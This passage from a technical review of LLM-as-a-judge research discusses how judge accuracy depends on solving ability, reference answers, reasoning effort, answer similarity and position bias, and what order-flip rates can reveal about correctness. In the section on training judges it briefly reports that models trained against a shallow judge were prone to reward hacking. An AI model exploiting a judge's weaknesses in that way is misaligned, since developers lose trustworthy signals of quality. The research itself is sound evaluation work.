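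Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, made the comparison question by question. They used 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and wrote 160 new ones on business and finance with the help of experts. Each new question took about an hour to create. Six models each answered every question once, giving 1,200 answers. Three analysts with finance degrees checked each answer against a reference solution that a person had written or corrected, and marked the whole answer wrong if any part was wrong. The team left out answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

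Five of the six models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, each judge saw one right and one wrong answer and had to choose between them. The team ran every judgment five times and took the majority verdict, then grouped the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. They also varied the reference answer in the prompt. The table gives the kappa between judge and analysts, as reported in the paper's 2026 revision.

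| Judge | Solved it, no reference | Solved it, own reference | Solved it, human reference | Failed it, no reference | Failed it, own reference | Failed it, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
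| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge did worse on the questions it had failed. GPT-4o's kappas without a reference correspond to an accuracy of 89% on questions it had solved and 65% on questions it had failed, assuming the right answer came first half the time. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, had a kappa indistinguishable from zero on the questions it had failed, so its verdicts on them carried no detectable information about which answer was right. That meets the definition of guessing, but only on those questions.

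An average over all questions doesn't show this split, because most of GPT-4o's verdicts concerned questions it could answer. It answered 75% of the MT-Bench questions and 68% of the finance questions correctly.

With a human reference in the prompt, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it failed rose from 0.30 to 0.83, although the questions and the answers under comparison stayed the same. This makes it less likely that those questions were hard to judge for reasons unrelated to solving them, such as long or obscure answers. Comparing two answers with a solution is easier than judging them unaided, but the result shows that GPT-4o could read these answers well enough and mostly lacked the solution.

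Giving a judge its own answer as a reference raised all five kappas on questions the judge had solved and none on questions it had failed, though some of the changes are within the margin of error. Some of the pairs contained the judge's own wrong answer, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. They would count this as self-preference, but a judge that solves the problem again and makes the same mistake would produce the same result.

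### Right, wrong and irrelevant references

To find out what made the human references useful, Krumdick and colleagues tried several substitutes. References from GPT-4o that people had verified as correct worked about as well as those written by people, so correctness mattered more than authorship. Wrong references led judges to reject many right answers, so a slightly wrong reference could be worse than none. References for unrelated questions did not lead to these rejections, presumably because judges could see that they were irrelevant.

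Judges sometimes recognized that a reference was wrong, overruled it and graded the answer correctly. More often, when a judge accepted an answer that contradicted its reference, it had misread one of them and stated that the two agreed.

Wrong references also occur in practice. In the original MT-Bench, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 for maths and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The formula gives ½ × |0 − 3 − 3| = 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. A judge that follows this reference will mark the correct area as wrong.

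Good references also helped weak judges catch up with stronger ones. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did with model-written references. Someone still has to supply or check those references, and the need is greatest for new models that may be better than any available judge. Statistical methods can use a small number of expert labels to correct a large number of judge verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no such method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

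### How the link changes with difficulty

Zhou and colleagues measured the link between solving and judging on a larger scale, using their 15 models as both solvers and judges. They defined a problem's difficulty as the models' average success rate on it, with 64 attempts per model. They scored judging by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing scores 50%.

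Over all problems, better solvers were better judges, almost in a straight line. Within narrower bands of difficulty, the pattern changed:

- On medium problems, which models solved 40% to 50% of the time, judging rose steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On easy problems (80% to 90%), it rose steadily at first, then much faster among models that solved more than about nine in ten.
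- On hard problems (10% to 30%), more capable models were barely better judges. In maths, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% after some early gains.

The flat line on hard problems is some evidence against a simple version of the third view, in which every gain in solving brings a gain in judging. The strongest models in the study were GPT-4o and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the line would stay flat for today's models.

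The judges' written reasoning suggests how solving ability limits judging. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the answer with their own, and that their solutions become less reliable as problems get harder. Another model checked the reasoning in cases where judges had rejected a right answer to a hard problem, and found an error in the judge's own solution in 39% of them. Faulty solving is therefore a major cause of these rejections, but it doesn't explain most of them.

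Difficulty had no such consistent effect on how often judges caught wrong answers. This may be because a judge can reject a bad solution by spotting a contradiction in it, without knowing the right answer.

### What extra reasoning adds

If judges fail because they can't solve the problem, more reasoning should help. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, lets the user set how much it reasons before answering. Tan and colleagues tested it on JudgeBench at three levels of reasoning.

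| Reasoning effort | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63 | 69 | 84 | 83 | 70.57 |
| Medium | 62 | 87 | 86 | 93 | 76.57 |
| High | 68 | 90 | 88 | 100 | 80.86 |

o3-mini judged 36 more pairs correctly at high effort than at low effort. Logic puzzles and similar reasoning problems accounted for 20 of these, and knowledge, the largest category, accounted for only seven. This makes sense if judges need to solve the problem, because more thinking can finish a deduction but can't supply a fact the model never learned. At high effort, o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly, so the weak coding scores of earlier judges did not come from faulty labels or pairs that were impossible to tell apart.

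*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same models. The study tested three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Reasoning made each model about ten points more accurate, averaged over the benchmark's four parts. The gain was 19 to 21 points on the reasoning part, which consists of maths and code.

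| Model | No thinking | No thinking, with a reference | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 65.8% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

References written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped the two larger models but not the smallest. Even a good reference doesn't help a judge that can't compare it with the answers. With thinking on, the smallest model still reached only 46.6% on the part of RewardBench with deliberately tricky chat comparisons. On safety questions, thinking added at most four points, and a written list of criteria worked better for the two larger models, probably because a judge can't deduce a safety policy that nobody has given it.

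Thinking also made the 4B model more consistent. On reasoning questions, its order consistency rose from 76% to 96%. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the wrong answers with extra words, the average consistency of the 4B model's verdicts was 83% with thinking and 74% without. Cues such as length and position apparently influence a judge more when it has not worked out the answer, which links this view to the previous one.

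RewardBench is an easy test by current standards, and Tan and colleagues suspect that some models saw its maths and coding items in training. The comparison still holds within each model, since both modes had the same training.

Later results show that the benefit of reasoning depends on the model and the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) reports that larger models gain less from reasoning because they already judge better without it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found almost no difference between default and low effort in deciding whether answers were accurate (96.5% and 96.4%). On the ambiguous items, accuracy was about 64% at both settings. For grading proofs, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that more effort raised the agreement of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 0.72 to 0.84, while Gemini 3.1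 Pro stayed at 0.84 with four times as much reasoning. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate a computer, found that a little reasoning was sometimes worse than none and suggests that a small budget cuts the model's thinking short.

Using the same effort for more votes does not seem to substitute for longer reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had models check competition maths solutions step by step. Its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything gets zero. gpt-oss-20b scored 59.7 at low effort and 70.9 at high effort, but taking the majority of up to 16 low-effort runs barely improved on a single run. Voting would have removed random slips if the model were mostly right, so its low-effort errors were not of that kind. The model had to work for longer to find many of the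 mistakes.

### How a judge learns to reason

Developers can also train a judge to reason. The older method, supervised fine-tuning, has the model imitate example verdicts. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model write its own reasoning and rewards it when the verdict turns out right. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained judges this way from two small Qwen 2.5 models, using 100,000 comparisons that GPT-4 had labelled with scores. Training repeats these steps:

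1. The model receives a question and two answers. The prompt tells it to reason first and then score each answer from 1 to 10, with markers around both parts.
2. It makes several attempts at the same comparison, which differ because of random sampling.
3. A program gives each attempt a reward. A correct layout earns 1 point. Preferring the same answer as GPT-4 earns 2 points, and a different preference costs 1.5. If the preference matches, the attempt can earn up to 1 more point for scores close to GPT-4's, and 0.2 for a gap between the scores at least as wide as GPT-4's.
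4. The program compares each reward with the others in its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)
5. An update makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. The method limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started.

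Suppose GPT-4 scored two answers 8 and 5, and the model makes three attempts at scoring them. The first attempt gives 8 and 5 and gets the full 4.2 points. The second gives 7 and 5 and gets 3.6, because the scores are close but the gap between them is too small. The third gives 5 and 7 and gets −0.5, because the penalty outweighs the point for layout. The mean is 2.43 and the standard deviation is 2.09, so the advantages are about 0.85, 0.56 and −1.40. The model learns to reason more as it did in the first two attempts and less as it did in the third.

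The reward doesn't check the reasoning itself. The method assumes that reasoning is worth reinforcing if it often leads to the right scores, meaning scores that agree with GPT-4. A judge trained this way could learn GPT-4's mistakes along with its good judgments.

Chen and colleagues therefore also tested their judges on PandaLM, a set of comparisons labelled by people. The 7B version agreed with people on 78.3% of them, compared with 73.6% for the same base model after supervised fine-tuning on the same data, and 64.0% for the base model without either kind of training. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, reached 78.7%. Adding a reward for longer reasoning did not change agreement and lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 75.1 to 71.3, so the benefit did not come from length alone.

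PandaLM covers mostly everyday requests, such as notes on the history of the United States, so these results provide little evidence about hard problems. The advantage over supervised fine-tuning on PandaLM was largest in the categories that needed the most reasoning, but there were only five categories.

Developers often use judges like these to train other models, where shallow reasoning causes another problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges trained to reason at different lengths. Models trained against the low-effort judge quickly earned high scores from it but were more prone to reward hacking, or exploiting a judge's weaknesses without giving better answers.

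### Whether checking is easier than solving

One objection to the third view is that people can often check an answer they could not have found. Splitting a large number into its prime factors is hard, but multiplying the factors to check them is easy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that solving requires searching a huge number of possibilities and checking does not. If this applied to LLM judges, they should stay reliable on problems well beyond those they can solve.

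When a question has only one right answer, a model that can solve it can also judge it, by solving it and comparing the answers. The objection is that judging does not always require solving. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that this depends on the task, and that solving can even be easier than judging when there are many acceptable answers. A programmer needs to write only one program that works, while a judge has to decide whether an unfamiliar program fails on any possible input. This may be why the 2024 models did better at solving JudgeBench's coding problems than at judging them, and why they mostly did better at judging in maths, where a wrong step can show that an answer is wrong.

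A judge may have nothing to work out when it checks a fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts and found that recognising one as true was reliably easier than recalling it, but only within a certain range of exposure to the fact in training.

Pandit and colleagues tested the objection directly on competition maths. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote solutions and later checked their own steps. On nearly every problem, a model checked a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. This result makes Pandit and colleagues optimistic that a judge need not be as strong as the model it checks.

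The comparison is an easy test, however. A judge that approves every step without checking is right whenever the step is correct, so its checking score equals the solving score. To score higher, a judge only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the great majority of steps, and its checking score was still higher than the solving score. In the same study, the models best at catching errors were roughly those best at solving such problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that catching errors may require some solving ability.

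Judges' verdicts on problems they had failed support the objection better. In tests by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had kappas of 0.30 and 0.39 on such questions without a reference, well above zero. Each model had only one attempt at each question, so some of that could come from questions it would have solved on a second. Similarly, judges reached a balanced accuracy of about 65% on the hard maths problems of Zhou and colleagues, where the average model solved at most 30%. Judges do seem able to check somewhat more than they can solve, but in both cases their accuracy was only about 65%, when guessing would give 50%.

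The judge loses this advantage if it first has to write the answer key. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing a key is a form of solving, so everything that relies on the key inherits its mistakes. The Arena-Hard prompt requires this step by having the judge write its own answer before comparing the candidates.

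## Whether hard problems or closely matched answers make verdicts unstable

Most judges changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. JudgeBench has harder problems, and its answers are also harder to tell apart because GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, while the two answers in an MT-Bench pair come from different models. Comparing the two benchmarks therefore doesn't separate the effect of problem difficulty from the effect of closely matched answers.

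The guessing view is correct only if verdicts are unstable because the problems are hard. If closely matched answers are enough to make verdicts unstable, verdicts should be just as unstable when judges compare closely matched answers on tasks that require no difficult reasoning.

### Two kinds of difficulty

The earlier problem of counting the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10 is easy, but pairs of solutions to it can be easy or hard to judge. A solution that reaches the correct answer, 19, is easy to tell from one that claims there are infinitely many, but harder to tell from a careful solution that miscounts and reaches 20.

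In a third kind of pair, both solutions reach 19 and explain it equally well. A judge that switches its preference when their order is swapped has made no mistake about correctness, although a tie would have been a better verdict. If the answers are 19 and 20, the same switch means that one of the two verdicts is wrong.

An order flip rate counts errors and switches between equally good answers alike. Every flip on JudgeBench involves an error, but some flips on general chat may not.

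### The same questions with closer answers

SAGE, the test presented in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, changes the answers but keeps the questions fixed. Its 650 questions come from RewardBench 2, which covers factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety and focus, and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has two sets of six answers:

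- In the easy set, six models of unequal strength wrote one answer each. They ranged from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B.
- In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers.

"Hard" here means that the answers are difficult to compare, not that the problem is difficult to solve. The SAGE team confirmed the difference between the hard and easy sets. A separate reward model gave more similar scores to the answers in the hard set, and 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two of those answers, against 7.3 minutes in the easy set.

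For each question, a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and may call a tie. The main score is the percentage of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. A win in one order and a tie in the other counts as a conflict. The table gives this score for all questions and for maths alone.

| Judge | All, easy set | All, hard set | Maths, easy set | Maths, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
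| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 25.0 | 6.0 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 26.9 | 7.5 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 33.1 | 9.8 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 39.6 | 14.1 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 38.8 | 12.6 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 | 41.5 | 16.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 43.6 | 10.4 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 46.7 | 14.7 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0 | 46.0 | 14.6 | 21.4 |
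| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 41.3 | 12.3 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 50.2 | 16.4 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 57.3 | 26.0 | 65.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 29.2 |

Every judge was less consistent overall on the hard set. The average inconsistency rate rose from 14.7% to 41.3%, which the team describes as an increase of about 200%. They write in their summary that the top models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The detailed results agree with this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 43.6% of pairs.

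The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of the conflicts could come from random variation between runs. To check, the team ran 800 pairs 20 times each and estimated that a verdict matches the most common one for its pair at least 97% of the time, so two verdicts would conflict by chance on at most about 6% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's writing style does not explain the result either, since one judge's inconsistency moved only from 38.8% to 38.6% when Qwen3-235B wrote the hard answers instead.

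SAGE also counts the fewest of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the count averaged 1.1 on the easy set and 4.1 on the hard set. Nearly all of the hard-set count comes from the same order inconsistency described above. The judge gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of the pairs, or an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs per question, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. That leaves only about 0.3 changes per question for other contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

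People also found the closer answers harder to judge. In a sample of 50 questions, human inconsistency rose from 14.5% on the easy set to 33.2% on the hard set. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between readers. They do not show that people are less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose 25% comes from comparing one judge with itself.

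SAGE is good evidence that the choice of answers can roughly triple inconsistency on the same problems. But the hard set has no answers from weak models, so its answers are probably better overall as well as more uniform. SAGE also doesn't label which answers are correct, so nobody can tell how many of the flips were between a right answer and a wrong one.

### Maths was not the least stable category

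The SAGE results also allow a rough comparison between question types, because the same models wrote the answers in every category. The results are averages over the 13 judges.

| Category | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 15.2% | 34.9% |
| Safety | 15.7% | 35.7% |
| Factuality | 12.3% | 42.5% |
| Precise instruction following | 17.6% | 43.7% |
| Focus | 13.1% | 48.7% |

Maths is in the middle of the easy-set column and has the lowest average in the hard-set column. It would be expected at or near the top of both if failed reasoning were the main cause of instability. In every category, changing the answers made more difference than changing the type of question.

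Ties may partly explain the low figure for maths. Gemini 2.5 Flash probably solved many of these problems in most or all of its six attempts, and a judge given two right answers can call a tie in both orders, which counts as consistent. Ties could also explain why Claude 3 Haiku was more consistent on the hard maths answers than on the easy ones. Llama 3.1 8B, the least consistent judge on the hard set, did worst on maths, as the guessing view predicts for a weak solver.

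Two further experiments suggest that judges lack both reasoning ability and a fixed standard. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b made it only slightly more consistent. Having a judge write a list of criteria once for each question, then apply it to every pair of answers, cut inconsistency by 16.1%. The SAGE team concludes that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next.

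### Measuring the answer gap

SAGE compares only two sets of answers. Shi, Ma and colleagues treated the gap as a sliding scale in *Judging the Judges*, which first appeared in 2024. Their 15 judges compared answers from 30 models with those of a fixed baseline model on MT-Bench, and answers from ten models with human-written ones on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. For each model they calculated

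answer gap = |win rate − ½|,

counting a tie or a flipped verdict as half a win. Order consistency rose with the gap for every judge and on both benchmarks, although there were many exceptions.

Part of this relationship follows from the formula. Suppose a judge flips on 40% of a model's pairs and prefers that model on all the others. The win rate is then 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the gap is 0.3. This is the largest possible gap at that flip rate, because the gap can never exceed half the order consistency. A large gap therefore guarantees high consistency, whatever the answers are like.

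Shi and colleagues also ran a regression, in which the judge, the models that wrote the answers and the task category all helped to predict order consistency. The type of task therefore seems to matter in its own right, though a category such as coding or roleplay is not a measure of difficulty. Their analysis was post hoc, and they call for studies of how task complexity and the answer gap interact.

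Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, avoid the circular measurement by using people's ratings to measure the gap between two texts. They used 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays that people had graded. Six small judges compared pairs of texts in both orders. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini's order consistency rose from 66% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps to 96% in the quarter with the largest. Gemma 3 4B's rose from 9% to 46%. In both collections, all six judges were more consistent on the widest gaps than on the narrowest.

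Deciding which of two passages is easier to read takes no difficult problem-solving, so small gaps can make verdicts unstable without a hard problem. Brocai and Becker argue that such flips are expected. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into a ranking, which gives each text a strength θ and sets

probability of preferring i to j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

With no gap, the probability is 50%, and two independent verdicts would differ half the time. With a gap of 2, the probability is 88%, and two verdicts would differ 21% of the time. With a gap of 4, they would differ about 3.5% of the time. On this account, a flip is a sign of a poor judge only when the gap is wide, because flips between close texts are ordinary noise. In their results, a judge's consistency on the widest gaps had a correlation of 0.90 with how well its ranking matched people's, compared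 with 0.25 for its consistency on the narrowest gaps.

Noise only partly explains what the judges did, because position was deciding the close pairs, and the favoured position depended on the material. Random flips would favour the first text about half the time. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict flipped, it had chosen the first text both times in 97% of cases on the reading passages but only 3% on the essays.

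### Unstable verdicts without hard problems

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* because they made the answers unusually similar. Four large open models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and a program sent drafts back until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. Four judges then chose the better of two summaries and could not declare a tie.

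The order flip rate ranged from 24% for gpt-oss-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, depending on the judge and prompt layout. Norman and colleagues measured a highest rate of 38% on JudgeBench. The judges and prompts differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but closely matched news summaries can produce as many flips as competition maths.

DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict when the summaries swapped places about as often as a judge choosing at random would, but its choices were not random. When the article came before the summaries, it was 52 times as likely to choose the summary in first position in both orders as to choose the one in second position in both. When the article came last, it favoured the one in second position. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

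Zarei and colleagues found that pairs with unstable verdicts were barely more similar than pairs with stable ones (average scores of 0.876 and 0.868, where 1 means identical in direction), which complicates the idea that similarity causes flips. They conclude that a judge falls back on position when it has little else to go on. However, their measures capture wording and sentence structure, and two similar summaries can still differ in quality if one contains a factual error.

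When judges could declare the summaries equal instead of being forced to choose one, and had to assess each criterion before the verdict, total disagreement between presentation orders fell by 44% to 65%. This total includes changes between a preference and a tie, so the judges did not simply replace one kind of inconsistency with another.

The answer gap still matters for much stronger judges. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, at high reasoning effort, ranked pairs of compounds by properties such as solubility more accurately when their true values were further apart. The link can also be weak. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found that order consistency was only slightly higher for pairs of research papers whose review scores differed more. Those pairs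 already differed clearly in quality, which may have left little room for a stronger effect.

The consistency results above all concern changes of order. There is less evidence about identical reruns. Ayyagari found that one judge had a disagreement rate of about 2.9% across reruns on answers from two models of unequal strength, regardless of which model's answer came first, but did not swap the order of near-ties on a large scale. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and found much higher rates, but mostly at temperature 1 instead of 0.

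### Harder maths with the kinds of pair kept apart

In maths, judges appear to be less accurate on harder problems. Stephan and colleagues asked judges to decide whether both, neither or only one of two answers was right. Llama 3.1 70B was correct on 90% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but on only 61% from MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows accuracy in percent for each kind of pair.

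| Judge and kind of pair | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all pairs | 90 | 74 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, same final answer | 95 | 80 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, different final answers | 70 | 57 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, exactly one right | 78 | 66 | 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, all pairs | 89 | 72 | 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, same final answer | 95 | 77 | 77 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, different final answers | 68 | 58 | 51 |
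| Qwen 2.5 14B, exactly one right | 77 | 69 | 80 |

On pairs with exactly one right answer, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was only six points lower on MATH than on GSM8K, and Qwen 2.5 14B's was three points higher. Five of the eight judges were more accurate on these pairs in MATH. The fall of nearly 30 points over all pairs must therefore come largely from the different mix of pairs in the two datasets.

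On average, the eight models solved 81% of the GSM8K problems, 67% of AQUA-RAT and 43% of MATH. If their mistakes were independent, both answers would be wrong in about 4% of GSM8K pairs and 33% of MATH pairs. Judges did worst when both answers were wrong and best when both were right, which happens less often as problems get harder.

The pairs with different final answers support this explanation. In each of them, either one answer is right or both are wrong. Llama 3.1 70B was correct on 72% of MATH pairs with one right answer, but on only 49% of all those with different answers. Even if it had misjudged every pair with two wrong answers, such pairs would have to make up about a third of the total to bring the average down that far. For GSM8K, the same calculation gives about a tenth. (Both are rough minimums, because the published averages give every combination of models equal weight.)

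Difficulty may still matter when one answer is right, because a change in the answer gap could have hidden its effect. This time the gap changed in the opposite direction. Without the weakest model, solve rates ranged over 23 points on GSM8K and 53 points on MATH. A right answer to a MATH problem was therefore more likely to be paired with a wrong one from a much weaker model, and these judges found such pairs easier.

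### A pair can be close for one judge and not for another

The two answers in a JudgeBench pair are closely matched only in style and length, since one is right and the other wrong. A judge that can solve the problem can detect that difference, but both answers may look equally plausible to a judge that can't.

This would explain a pattern in the results of Norman and colleagues that neither kind of difficulty explains alone. Kappa for their 21 judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, but only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. Order flip rates showed that the strongest judges were steadier on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while the weakest were much less steady. If JudgeBench pairs were close for every judge, the judges should have had similar scores there.

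On this reading, verdicts on hard problems are unstable because judges that can't solve the problems can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A stronger judge should give more stable verdicts on JudgeBench, but may still be unsure between two good summaries because their quality hardly differs. This is an interpretation, and a benchmark comparison can't confirm it.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

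A direct test would vary problem difficulty and the answer gap separately for the same judges:

1. Choose problems with known answers, half of which a panel of other models nearly always solves and half of which it rarely solves. Record which ones each judge can solve itself.
2. For each problem, prepare one right solution and two wrong ones. One wrong solution contradicts itself openly, and the other has a single subtle slip.
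3. Rewrite all the solutions in one style and at a similar length, so that judges cannot recognise the stronger writer.
4. Show each judge the right solution with each wrong one, in both orders and several times.

The three likely explanations predict different order flip rates.

| What makes verdicts unstable | Easy problem, obvious error | Easy problem, subtle error | Hard problem, obvious error | Hard problem, subtle error |
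|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | low | low | high | high |
| Closely matched answers | low | high | low | high |
| Being unable to solve the problem or see the error | low | low | low | high |

Pairs in which both solutions are right would serve as a control, since they show how often a judge changes its verdict when neither answer should win. Repeating each prompt unchanged would separate the effect of order from random variation.

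Zhou and colleagues come close to this design, since they varied the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the writers. Difficulty mainly affected verdicts on right answers, which judges accepted less often on harder problems. The writer's strength mainly affected verdicts on wrong answers.

A hard problem with two answers from a strong model combines both weaknesses. The judge may neither recognise the right answer nor find the fault in the wrong one, so its verdict may depend on position or chance. That favours the last row of the table. In their study, however, the judges saw one answer at a time and gave a single verdict on it, so the results measure accuracy, not how often a preference would change if the answers were swapped.

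## What consistency can and cannot show about correctness

Much of the evidence about judges consists of flip rates, which measure how often a judge changes its verdict when a tester reruns a prompt or swaps the order of two answers. Flip rates are common because testers can measure them without knowing which answer is right. But the guessing view is about correctness, so a flip rate supports it only if instability indicates how often a judge is right.

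A judge that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once, so a judge that does this often cannot be highly accurate. But one that rarely contradicts itself could have any level of accuracy.

### The limits that a disagreement rate sets

Suppose that each pair has one right answer and the judge must choose one. Two verdicts on a pair are then both right, both wrong or in conflict, and a conflict always contains exactly one error. If f is the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts and w is the share that the judge gets wrong both times, then

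average accuracy = 1 − f/2 − w.

Since w can be anything from 0 to 1 − f, average accuracy lies between f/2 and 1 − f/2. The argument applies to both reruns and swapped answers.

The average order flip rate on JudgeBench was 0.17 for the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in both orders. A judge with that rate can have an accuracy anywhere from 8.5% to 91.5%. Five of the tested judges had rates between 0.156 and 0.196, and their accuracy ranged from 70% to 87%. A rate of zero sets no limit on accuracy, because the judge may be right on every pair or wrong on every pair.

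If the judge may also call a tie, the lower limit disappears, because a judge that calls a tie once and picks the wrong answer once has made two errors. Neither limit applies to matters of taste, where two conflicting verdicts may both be reasonable.

### Different judges with the same rate

Even within these limits, very different judges can have the same disagreement rate. If each judge's runs are independent, every judge in this table disagrees with itself on 17% of reruns.

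| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs with ten identical verdicts in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer to 66% of pairs and tosses a coin on 34% | 83% | 66% |
| Has a 91% chance of being right on every pair | 91% | 37% |
| Has a 9% chance of being right on every pair | 9% | 37% |

The first judge guesses on 34% of cases. Two random guesses differ half the time, so it disagrees with itself on 17% of all cases. The other two judges don't guess, but they also disagree with themselves on 17% of cases (2 × 0.906 × 0.094).

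Extra runs can distinguish the first judge from the others. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a repeat disagreement rate of about 5% on Arena-Hard. If it had been equally likely to vary on every comparison, about 23% of its verdicts should have changed at least once in ten runs. If it had picked at random on a few comparisons and never varied on the rest, 10% should have changed. These expected figures ignore ties. The actual figure was 12.5%, much closer to 10% than to 23%. But even a thousand runs could not distinguish the second judge from the third without an answer key.

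### Disagreement too frequent for guessing

A very high disagreement rate can rule out random guessing as the sole explanation. If a judge gives each possible verdict with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent verdicts on the same item disagree with probability

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

This is largest when all the verdicts are equally likely, which gives one half for two verdicts and two thirds for three. The average would reach that maximum only if the verdicts were completely random on every item.

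*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports a higher rate. Before the main SAGE test, the team had three small judges compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed. Llama 3 8B gave conflicting verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs. A judge that ignored position and picked among the three verdicts at random would have done so on only 66.7%, so the order of the answers must have influenced Llama's verdicts. If Llama named the same position both times on some pairs and gave random verdicts on the rest, the first group would have to make up at least 29% of all pairs.

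Qwen 2.5 7B was even less consistent in the main test, with conflicts on 81.5% of the closely matched pairs. The other two judges in the preliminary test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (25.3%) and Qwen3-4B (44.4%), were below the limit. Their rates alone don't show whether position or chance caused the conflicts.

### Stable judges that are often wrong

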